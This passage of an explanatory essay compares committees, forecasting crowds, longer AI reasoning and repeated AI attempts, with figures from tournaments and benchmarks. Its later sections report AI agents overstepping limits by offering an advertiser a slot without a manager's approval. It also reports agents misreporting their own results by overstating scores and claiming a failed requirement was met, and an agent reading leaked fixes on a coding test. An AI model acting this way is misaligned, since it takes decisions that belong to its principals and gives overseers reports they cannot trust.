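In the 2005 published version of *Are two heads better than one?*, Blinder and Morgan report that neither the members' average or median play nor the best member's play could explain the groups' results. Something in their interaction seems to have helped, as in the Buenos Aires debates about quantities.

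Clare Lombardelli, James Proudman and James Talbot of the Bank of England ran a similar experiment, also published in 2005, with students at the London School of Economics who knew some economics. The students set interest rates for a simple simulated economy, alone and in committees of five, and the committees again did better. Voting accounted for part of the improvement because it kept one member's bad decision from setting the rate. The researchers attributed the rest to members learning from each other's choices. Every committee had five members, so the experiment couldn't show whether larger ones would have done better.

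Blinder and Morgan tested the effect of group size in a later experiment at Berkeley. Morgan recruited 200 students who had taken at least one macroeconomics course, according to Newswise's *Study suggests role of chief economist may be inflated*. *Leadership in Groups* reports that groups of eight beat groups of four by only a very small margin. Groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one, and groups again outperformed individuals.

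The Bank of England's committee has nine members and the Federal Reserve's has twelve voting seats. The Berkeley result gives little reason to expect committees this large to set rates much better than four people would, if all the members work from the same figures, as the students did. But real committee members may also hear from businesses in different regions or specialise in different parts of the economy, so a ninth member could know something important that the other eight don't. The experiments on hidden profiles suggest that this member might not mention it.

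## Forecasting tournaments: more forecasters, more effort and teams

Forecasters of political and economic events often give a probability, such as a 90% chance that a prime minister will resign by January. One outcome isn't enough to judge such a forecast, so tournaments average each person's score over many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the prime minister resigns and 0.9² = 0.81 if not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

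Forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. If an event is 70% likely, someone who says 70% scores 0.21 on average, while someone who says 90% scores 0.25. No forecaster or group, however large, can expect to score below 0.21 on such a question.

### How many forecasters are enough

Anyone can forecast on the website Metaculus, which shows a median of all the forecasts, weighted toward recent ones. Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* scored this median on 626 yes-or-no questions, a quarter of the way through each question's life. Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score about 0.012 lower, although the data were also compatible with no improvement.

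This comparison can mislead because popular questions differ from unpopular ones. They may be easier, or they may be heated political questions that attract inexperienced forecasters. Another Metaculus analysis, *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, found that groups of a fixed size, such as the five forecasters with the best records on each question, also scored better on popular questions. Since these groups were no larger on popular questions, those questions were probably easier, though the top five are also better when they come from a bigger crowd.

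Following the same questions as their crowds grow avoids this problem. Rethink Priorities did so for 163 questions that eventually attracted between 32 and 90 forecasters:

| Forecasters so far | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.236 |
| 4 | 0.232 |
| 8 | 0.197 |
| 16 | 0.193 |
| 32 | 0.179 |

Going from two forecasters to eight improved the score by 0.039, and going from eight to 32 improved it by only 0.018. These figures may overstate the benefit of adding forecasters, because the later forecasters had also seen later news. Charles Dillon, who did the analysis, concluded that he would trust a forecast from ten people about as much as one from 30.

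nikos (2023), in *More Is Probably More*, took questions with at least 150 early forecasters and repeatedly drew smaller groups at random from the same people. The average score kept improving as the groups grew. How much it varied from one random group to another fell steeply up to about 30 members and changed little after that.

Going from 100 forecasters to 200 seemed to help almost as much, in percentage terms, as going from 10 to 20. That is surprising because in the averaging formula the later doubling removes only a tenth as much squared error. Part of the reason is probably that a small random group is more likely to miss the newest forecasts, so nikos thinks the analysis somewhat overestimates the benefit of a larger crowd.

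In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) drew crowds of 5 to 75 forecasters from a large research tournament and examined their forecasts 30 days before each outcome. With untrained forecasters, larger crowds made simple averages only slightly more accurate. About ten forecasters seem to provide most of the benefit, and about 30 seem to make the result fairly dependable.

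### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored that tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based groups competed, and one, the Good Judgment Project, produced the best forecasts in both of the first two years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments that the project ran on its own forecasters.

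The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of up to 25, and to take a training course or not. The most effective course took about 45 minutes and taught people to check how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. Team members could share news and criticise each other's reasoning, but each made their own forecasts. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into five teams of 12.

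Mellers and colleagues add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score, so we have to halve their figures to match the scale above. These are the average scores of individual forecasters in the second year:

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
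| In teams, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks, training alone reduced the score by 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and the two together by 28%. Superforecasters scored another 32% lower than members of trained teams. People could choose which questions to answer, but training and teamwork still helped after the researchers adjusted for question difficulty.

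The teams had also received advice on how to work together, so just putting people in a group might help less. In the first year, some people worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts. They did better than people who worked alone without seeing it and worse than team members, which suggests that exchanging news and reasons gave teams an extra benefit. Within teams, people who wrote more comments were slightly more accurate, though this may be because keener forecasters comment more.

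Teams could still forecast badly. One question was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. This seemed unlikely until a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death that December. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone.

If the superforecasters had only been lucky, their results should have fallen back towards the average the next year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) reports that this didn't happen in either of two years. Their skill was therefore probably real, but they also had able teammates and a flattering label. They weren't assigned to the elite teams at random, so we can't tell how much skill, teammates and the label each contributed.

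### Why effort is hard to judge

Superforecasters also worked much harder than members of regular teams. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6, and answered 95 questions, compared with 61. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a study of 743 participants, found that people who deliberated for longer and updated more often were more accurate. In 2020, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that people who made frequent small changes to their forecasts did better than those who made rare large ones.

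This is weak evidence that time itself improves forecasts, because the forecasters chose how long to spend. People who know and care more about world politics may both return to a question more often and forecast it better.

Updating also brings in new evidence. Suppose there is a steady risk of a coup that adds up to 20% over 100 days. If there has been no coup after 50 days, the chance of one in the remaining 50 is only about 11%. A forecast of 20% made at the start and never updated is now too high, however carefully the forecaster thought on the first day. The tournament scored forecasts every day, so it penalised people for not updating. Forecasts of 100% made soon after a question opened were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made near the end.

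The tournament's experiments didn't control how long people spent on a question. But the benefits of training and teamwork remained when Mellers and colleagues adjusted for how often and how early people made forecasts, so extra updating doesn't fully explain those benefits.

### Moving the average away from 50%

An average of probabilities is often too cautious because it doesn't combine the evidence that different forecasters hold. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each finds an independent clue that makes an event 70% likely. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew both clues would multiply the odds, 7 to 3 by 7 to 3, and get 49 to 9, or about 84%.

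Extremising corrects for this by moving an averaged probability p away from 50%:

pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

With a = 2, an average of 0.70 becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84, which is the forecast someone with both clues would make. If both forecasters had read the same article, there would be only one clue, and the right value of a would be 1, which leaves the average unchanged. The best value of a therefore depends on how much of their evidence the forecasters share.

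*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a method of this kind with one adjustable number, developed using forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. The method averages the logarithms of the forecasters' odds and then extremises the result.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give another reason for the correction. Someone who should say 99% can err upwards by at most one point but downwards by many, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. The median avoids this problem, but in the tournament's first-year data it still needed extremising, as we would expect if forecasters held different evidence:

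| Forecasts combined | Best value of a | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Average, self-rated experts | 2.43 | 21% |
| Median, self-rated experts | 1.78 | 9% |
| Average, self-rated non-experts | 3.08 | 29% |
| Median, self-rated non-experts | 2.34 | 17% |

Non-experts needed a larger correction, probably because each of them had less of the evidence. These gains are probably overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose the values of *a* that worked best on the same questions they scored. They also left out a seemingly misleading question on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremising makes such mistakes worse. If an event rated 70% likely doesn't happen, moving the forecast to 84% raises its Brier score from 0.49 to 0.71. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* also warns that the freedom to choose *a* is a reason for scepticism.

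### Less noise mattered most

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, used a statistical model to study why training, teamwork and selection worked, dividing the gains into three parts. Bias is a general tendency to rate change as too likely or too unlikely. Information is how well forecasters pick up signals related to the outcome. Noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. This definition of noise is slightly broader than the usual one because it includes variation that forecasters may share, as when several people react in the same way to irrelevant news.

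The figures are for forecasts 30 days before the outcome. They show how much each change reduced the Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score:

| Comparison | From less bias | From more information | From less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained individuals against untrained individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained teams against trained individuals | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

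Noise mattered most in every comparison. Reducing it accounted for nearly all the benefit of training, although the course was meant to correct biases. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the course helped people turn vague hunches into consistent numbers, for example by showing that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 while 90% means only 9 to 1. The superforecasters' advantage likewise seems to have come more from consistency than from unusual insight into the news. In the model, there was only a 73% probability that they were less biased than the trained teams, but it was almost certain that they were less noisy.

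The division depends on the model, and a pattern the model doesn't capture could be counted as noise. Satopää and colleagues tested the model on simulated data and found that it usually recovered the right values, which makes a large mistake less likely.

The result also helps explain why extra forecasters add so little. Simple averaging works almost entirely by removing noise, and a few people are enough to remove most of it. In the 2022 analysis of aggregation methods, averaging untrained people's probabilities improved the Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but about 0.02 of that gain was lost, mainly because averaging pulled forecasts towards 50%. Larger crowds didn't correct that pull. A more complicated method, which pushes forecasts further from 50% as the crowd grows, benefited more from additional people.

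Teams reduce noise before anyone averages their forecasts, so averaging has less noise left to remove. Satopää and colleagues found this when they mixed team members with people who had worked alone. We therefore can't simply add the benefits of teamwork and averaging together.

### A few strong forecasters against the crowd

Most of the evidence from Metaculus suggests that a few well-chosen forecasters can't match a large crowd, though a well-chosen few may do so when estimating quantities. *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* ranked forecasters by their records before each question opened and combined the forecasts of the best 5 to 30. The full crowd, which included them, almost always did better on average. The top five did worse than even the combined forecast of everyone else. Groups of the top 20 or more reliably beat the remaining forecasters, but only on questions with fewer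 than 200 forecasters.

Part of the crowd's advantage may come from fresher forecasts, since someone in a crowd of hundreds has usually updated recently, while the forecasts of five people can go out of date. The ranking was also based partly on participation, so it may not have identified the best forecasters.

*Crowd Prediction Systems*, published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025, used evidence from the Good Judgment Project to compare small crowds of elite forecasters with larger crowds of less accomplished ones. The small crowds did better, both when people traded on a prediction market and when they reported probabilities in teams. The elite forecasters had been the best of thousands, and the larger crowds didn't include them, whereas the full crowd on Metaculus included the top forecasters as well as everyone else.

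Metaculus also has its own formula, which uses everyone's forecasts, gives more weight to people with better records and moves the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. It beat both the full crowd's median and the select groups in most comparisons, though its advantage over the median may be smaller on questions with more forecasters.

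## AI models given more time to reason

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it thinks for longer by writing more before it answers. Companies have trained reasoning models to work through a problem in writing first, trying out approaches, calculating and looking for mistakes. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the model can use earlier results, much as a person uses scratch paper.

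Users usually control how long a model reasons through an effort setting. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI's setting runs from none to max, Anthropic's runs from low to max, and Google offers a similar choice of thinking levels. Researchers can also impose a length in tokens by cutting the model off at the limit and adding the word "Wait" if it starts to finish early. With either method, they can give the same model the same problems with more or less thinking, and the model keeps no memory of the previous run, which is impossible with a chess player or a doctor.

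Within any one setting, though, a model still writes more on hard problems than on easy ones. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 was right on 83.8% of the easiest puzzles and 5.7% of the hardest. The models in that study averaged between 4,000 and 11,000 tokens of working on the easiest puzzles and between 20,000 and 61,000 on the hardest. The long answers were less accurate because the puzzles were harder, as with slow chess moves.

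### What a logarithmic law implies

In September 2024, OpenAI published results for its first reasoning model, o1. Its accuracy on competition mathematics rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the computation it used to answer. If T is the number of tokens, such a law has the form

accuracy = a + b·log₂T,

so each doubling of T adds the same b percentage points. Suppose b is 5 and the model is right 40% of the time with 500 tokens. It reaches 45% with 1,000 tokens, 50% with 2,000 and 65% with 16,000. The first five points cost 500 extra tokens and the last five cost 8,000, so the gain per token has fallen to a sixteenth. Getting from 40% to 90% would take ten doublings, or 512,000 tokens.

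The law still predicts more improvement from longer reasoning than the diffusion model, in which accuracy levels off. The law can't hold forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. How soon it fails depends on the AI model and the task.

### Two models from early 2025

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, imposed limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens on two fairly small open models, R1-32B and s1-32B. The problems were 60 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. From the accuracy figures, we can work out the gain for each doubling:

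| Token limit | R1-32B accuracy | Points gained per doubling | s1-32B accuracy | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | – | 24.8% | – |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 4.8 | 33.2% | 4.2 |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 8.7 | 41.8% | 8.6 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 7.3 | 47.1% | 5.3 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 1.1 | 45.8% | −1.3 |

The gain from each doubling of the token limit rose and then fell sharply, whereas under a logarithmic law it would have stayed the same. Both models did slightly better at 12,000 tokens than at 16,000. On 198 graduate-level science questions, R1-32B's score peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000. The best limit also depended on difficulty. In a separate set of maths problems, it was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest and 7,500 for the hardest.

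Zhou and colleagues also counted how often further reasoning changed R1-32B's answers. At 1,000 tokens, they reported 142 changes from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong. At 7,000 tokens the numbers were 55 and 60, and at 16,000 they were 11 and 83.

These counts can't all be correct as described. Each is supposed to cover every change from its starting limit up to 16,000 tokens. From 8,000 tokens on, they show 43 changes for the better and 61 for the worse, yet accuracy rose by 1.1 points over the same range. The accuracy figures also don't correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 60, although the researchers describe running each problem once. The rise and plateau fit what others have found, but the exact point where further reasoning starts to do harm is doubtful.

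Forcing the models to continue after they had tried to stop may also have caused some of the harm. *Think More or Read More?* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that a larger allowance can't hurt, because the model could always write the same short piece of working as before. That is reasonable if the model can stop early, but these models couldn't. Zhou and colleagues reply that R1-32B also did worse on long answers when it could stop freely. It was right 71.9% of the time when it used fewer than 4,000 tokens and 44.7% when it used more than 12,000. But it wrote most on the harder problems, so these figures don't show whether the extra length caused the errors.

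### When reconsidering pays

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, give a formula for the effect of a second look. Let p be the share of problems the model has right beforehand, r the share of its wrong answers that it then repairs, and d the share of its right answers that it spoils. Accuracy changes by

(1 − p)r − pd,

which is a gain only if p is less than r/(r + d).

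Suppose that when a model reviews its answers, it corrects 30% of the wrong ones and spoils 10% of the right ones. Reviewing then improves accuracy only if fewer than 75% of the answers were right to begin with. A model that starts with 50% right gains 10 percentage points, while one that starts with 90% right loses 6, because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. This may be why the models in the Zhou experiment peaked so early on easy problems.

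The formula also produces diminishing returns. If the model keeps correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones at the same rates, its accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, 66% and 69.6%, and approaches 75% without passing it. In practice the ceiling is probably lower, because the answers that are still wrong after several rounds are the hardest for the model to correct. A model that never changed a right answer to a wrong one would not have this ceiling.

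Yang and colleagues measured how a second look at their answers changed the scores of two cheap models. The recent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 46 to 48 right out of 60 on maths, and from 99 to 98 out of 100 on programming. The older Qwen3-Next went from 31 to 30 on maths and stayed at 76 on programming. None of these changes is distinguishable from chance. One of Flash's two gains on maths came from filling in an answer it had left blank. Its loss on programming came when its critique reached its length limit and it then submitted nothing.

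On 160 office tasks in simulated apps, Flash completed 78 when it worked straight through, but only 55 when it stopped to review its progress after every two steps. With the reviews, it failed 34 tasks it had otherwise completed, and completed 11 it had otherwise failed. This may be partly because actions in an app can't always be undone, so bad advice in the middle of a task does lasting damage.

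Using a better model also improved accuracy more than having the same model reconsider its answers. Reconsidering raised Flash's maths score from 77% to 80% and its cost from about 5 cents a problem to 10. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95% answering only once, at about the same cost.

### Some models reason well for longer

Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, sampled several answers to each problem from eight open models, then compared each model's shorter answers with its longer ones. They used only problems on which a model had produced both. These are four of the six reasoning models:

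| Model | Easy problems, short answers | Easy problems, long answers | Hard problems, short answers | Hard problems, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |

Every model did better with short answers on easy problems. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was twice as accurate when it wrote more, while R1 was less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues suspect the difference comes from training, since one common training method favours certain answer lengths.

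The models chose these lengths, so the table doesn't show what would happen if someone made R1 write less. An attempt that starts badly tends to run long, because the model has to recover, and is also more likely to end up wrong. The gain for Qwen3-32B is stronger evidence because it goes against that tendency. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### The "21 of 36" result

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They ran four models at two effort settings each on tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 tests, a result that Yang and colleagues cite. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues say in their abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, and later papers have repeated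 this. But the 21 cases include ties, so the result shows only that in most runs, higher effort did not improve accuracy.

If the effort setting made no difference, we would expect scores to fall by chance in about half the comparisons and stay level in a few, much as they did here. The result is therefore evidence that extra effort did little for these agents, but not that it harmed them. The models are also old. Three were Claude models released in 2025 and the fourth was OpenAI's o4-mini. For the Claude models, "high" effort meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, a quarter of the longest limit in the Zhou experiment.

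### Newer models at every effort level

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models from mid-2026. These are the results for two of OpenAI's, the cheap GPT-5.6-luna and the stronger GPT-5.6-sol, on that year's AIME problems, graduate-level science questions, and tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer:

| Model and test | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
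|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, maths | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| Sol, maths | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Luna, science | 64.0% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Sol, science | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Luna, computer tasks | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Sol, computer tasks | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |

A little reasoning tripled luna's score in maths. Further increases in effort added much less, but partly because luna was already solving most of the problems. Its error rate in maths still fell from 24.3% at low effort to 3.3% at extra high effort. On the computer tasks, where it had more room to improve, its gains hardly slowed.

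Sol solved 76 of the 89 computer tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high. At the higher setting it failed eight tasks it had solved before and solved five it had failed. All eight models were prone to such losses, but the losses may be due to chance, because Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per setting and a model can fail a task on one run and pass it on the next. When they ran another set of tasks four times, such losses were about as frequent as chance would produce.

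Other reports on 2026 models fit the same pattern. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), accuracy rose smoothly with effort on eight reasoning tests, but it plateaued and dipped at points when agents did coding and computer tasks. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found sharply diminishing returns beyond moderate effort in every model family it covered, and in a few families accuracy was lower at the top setting.

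Some of the apparent benefit of more reasoning came from looking up answers. One test asks agents to fix faults in real software, and the files included a history that could contain the fix. Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high, while its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When the researchers removed the history and blocked most of the internet, Sol scored 59.1% at both settings. The test had only 44 tasks. Some other models still gained from effort in the corrected test, including Kimi K3, which rose from 54.5% to 70.5%.

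Higher effort also wasted money on easy problems. On tasks that a model could solve at every setting, the top setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Sun and colleagues got better value by starting at the lowest setting and moving to the highest only after an outside check rejected the answer. Compared with always using top effort, this raised sol's success rate on the computer tasks from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%. (The percentages differ slightly from those in the table because the set of tasks was different.) Part of the gain comes from the second attempt, and the method works only if there is something to check the answer against.

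The strongest recent models still score higher at higher effort settings, usually by a few points. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that high effort raised the scores of five out of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 71.0 to 76.8 at 4.8 times the cost, or about 2.5 points per doubling of cost. The sixth model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, got worse. On tasks that called for initiative, it passed 52% of runs at the default setting and 27% at high effort. At high effort it wrote 26% more but used its tools 54 times per run instead of 89, so it seems to have spent the extra effort thinking rather than gathering information.

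A few tests show much larger gains. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which tests how agents use unfamiliar tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of the harder five-task sequences at its lowest effort setting and 90% at its highest. Gains were far smaller in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which tested models on pictures that people find easy. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% with no reasoning and 10.6% at extra high effort, which cost almost a hundred times as much. That is little more than one point per doubling of the cost. Spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 didn't help. The models had failed to get the right details out of the image, and more reasoning couldn't supply them, the same difficulty faced by people who had to choose a car from memory.

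### Sixty hours on one problem

All these experiments lasted minutes or hours, and most found that returns shrink quickly. The best evidence against this finding comes from very long runs on problems with checkable answers.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, used to prove who sent a message. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK of a kind that earlier researchers had proved would make an attack possible, though they had not shown whether anyone could find one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸,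 a factor of about 67 million.

Several copies of the model worked together on the attack, and a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography helped them keep track of ideas. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it. The model then wrote a program that carried out the whole attack. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, the program took a few hours to break a weakened version of HAWK that the designers had published as a challenge. The post adds that the attack extends well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

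AI models have also solved well-known problems in mathematics. Anthropic mentions that OpenAI researchers resolved the unit distance conjecture with GPT, and that Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question about polynomials. Proofs can be checked even more strictly than an attack on a signature scheme, because a computer can verify every step if the proof is in a formal language such as Lean.

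### Why checking keeps errors from piling up

Without a check, a longer chain of reasoning has more chances to go wrong. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each is right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the whole argument is right only 37% of the time. With 10,000 steps, it's right about once in 22,000 attempts.

If a check catches 99% of wrong steps and the model redoes them, the argument with 1,000 steps is right 99% of the time, and the one with 10,000 steps is right 90% of the time. Most mistakes then create some extra work instead of ruining the result. In an argument with a million steps, that check would still miss too many mistakes, so a computer would have to verify every step.

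A check also stops the model from abandoning a right answer, because an answer that passes is final. This reduces d to zero in the formula for reconsidering. The accuracy of the model that repairs 30% of its wrong answers then rises from 50% to 65%, 76% and 83%, and is no longer limited to 75%. More time keeps helping as long as the model has some chance of finding the answer on each try.

A model's work has to be checked against something other than its own opinion. At higher effort, agents in experiments by Sun and colleagues spent more time verifying their work, whether they passed or failed the task. In one case, sol reported that its solution met a numerical requirement, but the solution failed that requirement in the test program. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that took explicit steps to verify a result, such as writing tests for their code, were 13% to 87% more likely to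 succeed, depending on the set of tasks. Some of that difference may arise because easier tasks are also easier to test.

In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to build simple statistical models that could match published ones, with a score of 1 meaning a match. Increasing the time Claude's program could run from 30 minutes to 150 left the average score at 0.88. Letting Claude test and improve its work for five hours raised the average to 0.96. This improvement could be chance, since there were only nine tasks, or could come from the extra background material Claude was able to read in the longer runs.

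### When checking is slow or impossible

The extra reasoning behind Anthropic's second result became useful only after people had done even more work to check it. Mythos Preview also found a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher. At first it kept concluding that there was nothing to find, and a researcher had to tell it several times to look for something new. It then worked out the attack in about a week. The attack needs far too much data for anyone to run it, so two researchers spent nearly a month checking it before they were satisfied that it was correct.

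We also can't infer the usual return on a long run from these successes, because companies announce the runs that worked and we don't know how many others of the same length found nothing. Nor do we know what Mythos Preview would have found in six hours, or in 600.

A model can't check an interest-rate decision or a choice between job candidates by running a test a thousand times. The closest evidence on such judgements comes from *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), which placed current models in simulated workplaces for a day. The work was technically easy, but the model had to judge what it was allowed to decide, promise or share. In one task, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 had to rearrange a television schedule. In two runs out of three, it offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed.

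With higher effort, agents failed to do something required 30% less often, but did something forbidden only 10% less often. One possible reason is that an agent rechecking its list can notice an email it forgot to send, but an agent that wrongly believes it is allowed to offer the slot won't notice the mistake however often it checks. In the diffusion model, that agent's pull is towards the wrong answer.

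More effort doesn't seem to make agents better judges of their own work either. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), agents built statistical models and reported how well they had done. In 83% of its runs, Anthropic's Claude Code reported a better score on one measure than the evaluators found, and this overconfidence showed no sign of decreasing as effort rose.

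## Many AI models answering one question

Instead of letting one model reason for longer, people can ask it the same question many times or put the question to several different models. They then have to get one answer out of many. They can test each answer, for example by running a program that the model wrote. They can take a vote or an average. Or they can let the models discuss the question until they agree. In all these cases, every model attempts the whole question. (Agents that divide up a job are the subject of the next section.)

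### Why one right answer can be enough

Extra attempts help most when people can test the answers. Coverage is the chance that at least one attempt is right. For k independent attempts that each have a chance p of success, it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same as for a group of people working on a puzzle. With p = 5%, coverage is about 40% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. So a model that nearly always fails can still solve the problem if there is a way to identify the correct attempt.

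A vote can't rescue such a model, because extra votes help only when the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on half of the problems and 5% of the time on the other half, and all its wrong answers to a given problem are the same:

| Attempts | Majority vote is right | At least one attempt is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| 11 | 38% | 72% |
| 101 | 49% | 99.7% |
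| No limit | 50% | 100% |

Voting accuracy levels off at 50% because the model's most common answer is right on half of the problems. Coverage keeps rising with more attempts, since each attempt at any problem has some chance of being right.

In practice, some problems have almost no chance. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, had small open models write programs, up to 50 times per task. Tests picked one program from each batch, and separate hidden tests decided whether it was right. These are the results for a 2024 model, Qwen2.5-Coder, in its version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training):

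| Set of tasks | One attempt | 50 attempts, model's own tests pick | 50 attempts, supplied tests pick | Coverage of 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 69.6% | 77.5% | 78.6% | 87.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 82.6% | 84.1% | 90.9% | 92.7% |
| BigCodeBench | 47.9% | 56.2% | 67.8% | 76.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.3% | 28.0% | 33.7% | 37.1% |

On LiveCodeBench, a set of hard competition problems, the model had written a correct program for 43% of the tasks after 500 attempts. This coverage was only about six percentage points higher than after 50 attempts. Tests can't help with the remaining tasks because none of the model's programs for them were correct.

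Most of the gain came from the first few attempts. On MBPP+, with the supplied tests, four attempts gave 83% of the improvement from 50 attempts, and eight gave 93%. With eight attempts, the model also matched or beat a single attempt by a version more than four times its size on all four sets. Much of the larger version's advantage was that it solved the same tasks more reliably, and a smaller model can make up for that with repeated attempts.

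### How a weak test sets a ceiling

The table also shows that the tests often failed to pick out a right program when there was one. A test that accepts some wrong answers limits what extra attempts can achieve. Suppose a test accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, and we submit one of the accepted answers at random. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

p/(p + (1 − p)f).

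With p = 5% and f = 10%, this ceiling is 34%. The final answer is right 27% of the time with ten attempts and 34% with a hundred, after which more attempts don't help. Coverage rises from 40% to 99% over the same range. If the test accepts only 1% of wrong answers, the ceiling is 84%. A better test can therefore help far more than extra attempts.

On BigCodeBench, Galanti and colleagues measured how much accuracy the model lost by writing its own tests. After 500 attempts, it produced at least one right program for about 80% of the tasks, but the method for choosing a program picked a right one for only 55%. Even a perfect method could have reached only 62% from the same test results, because right and wrong programs often passed and failed the same tests. Having a larger model write the tests changed accuracy by only 0.5 and 1.2 points on the two sets where the researchers tried it. The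 tests probably left out the situations in which the wrong programs failed.

### One long attempt or eight short ones

Someone with a fixed budget can pay for a long piece of reasoning or for several short attempts. Galanti and colleagues compared the two using a pair of models with the same design and size, Qwen3-30B-A3B. One version answers directly and the other reasons first. The supplied tests again chose among the attempts:

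| Set of tasks | One short attempt | Eight short attempts | One long attempt | Eight long attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.9% | 79.3% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 87.9% | 89.9% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 43.8% | 53.0% | 51.7% | 62.2% |

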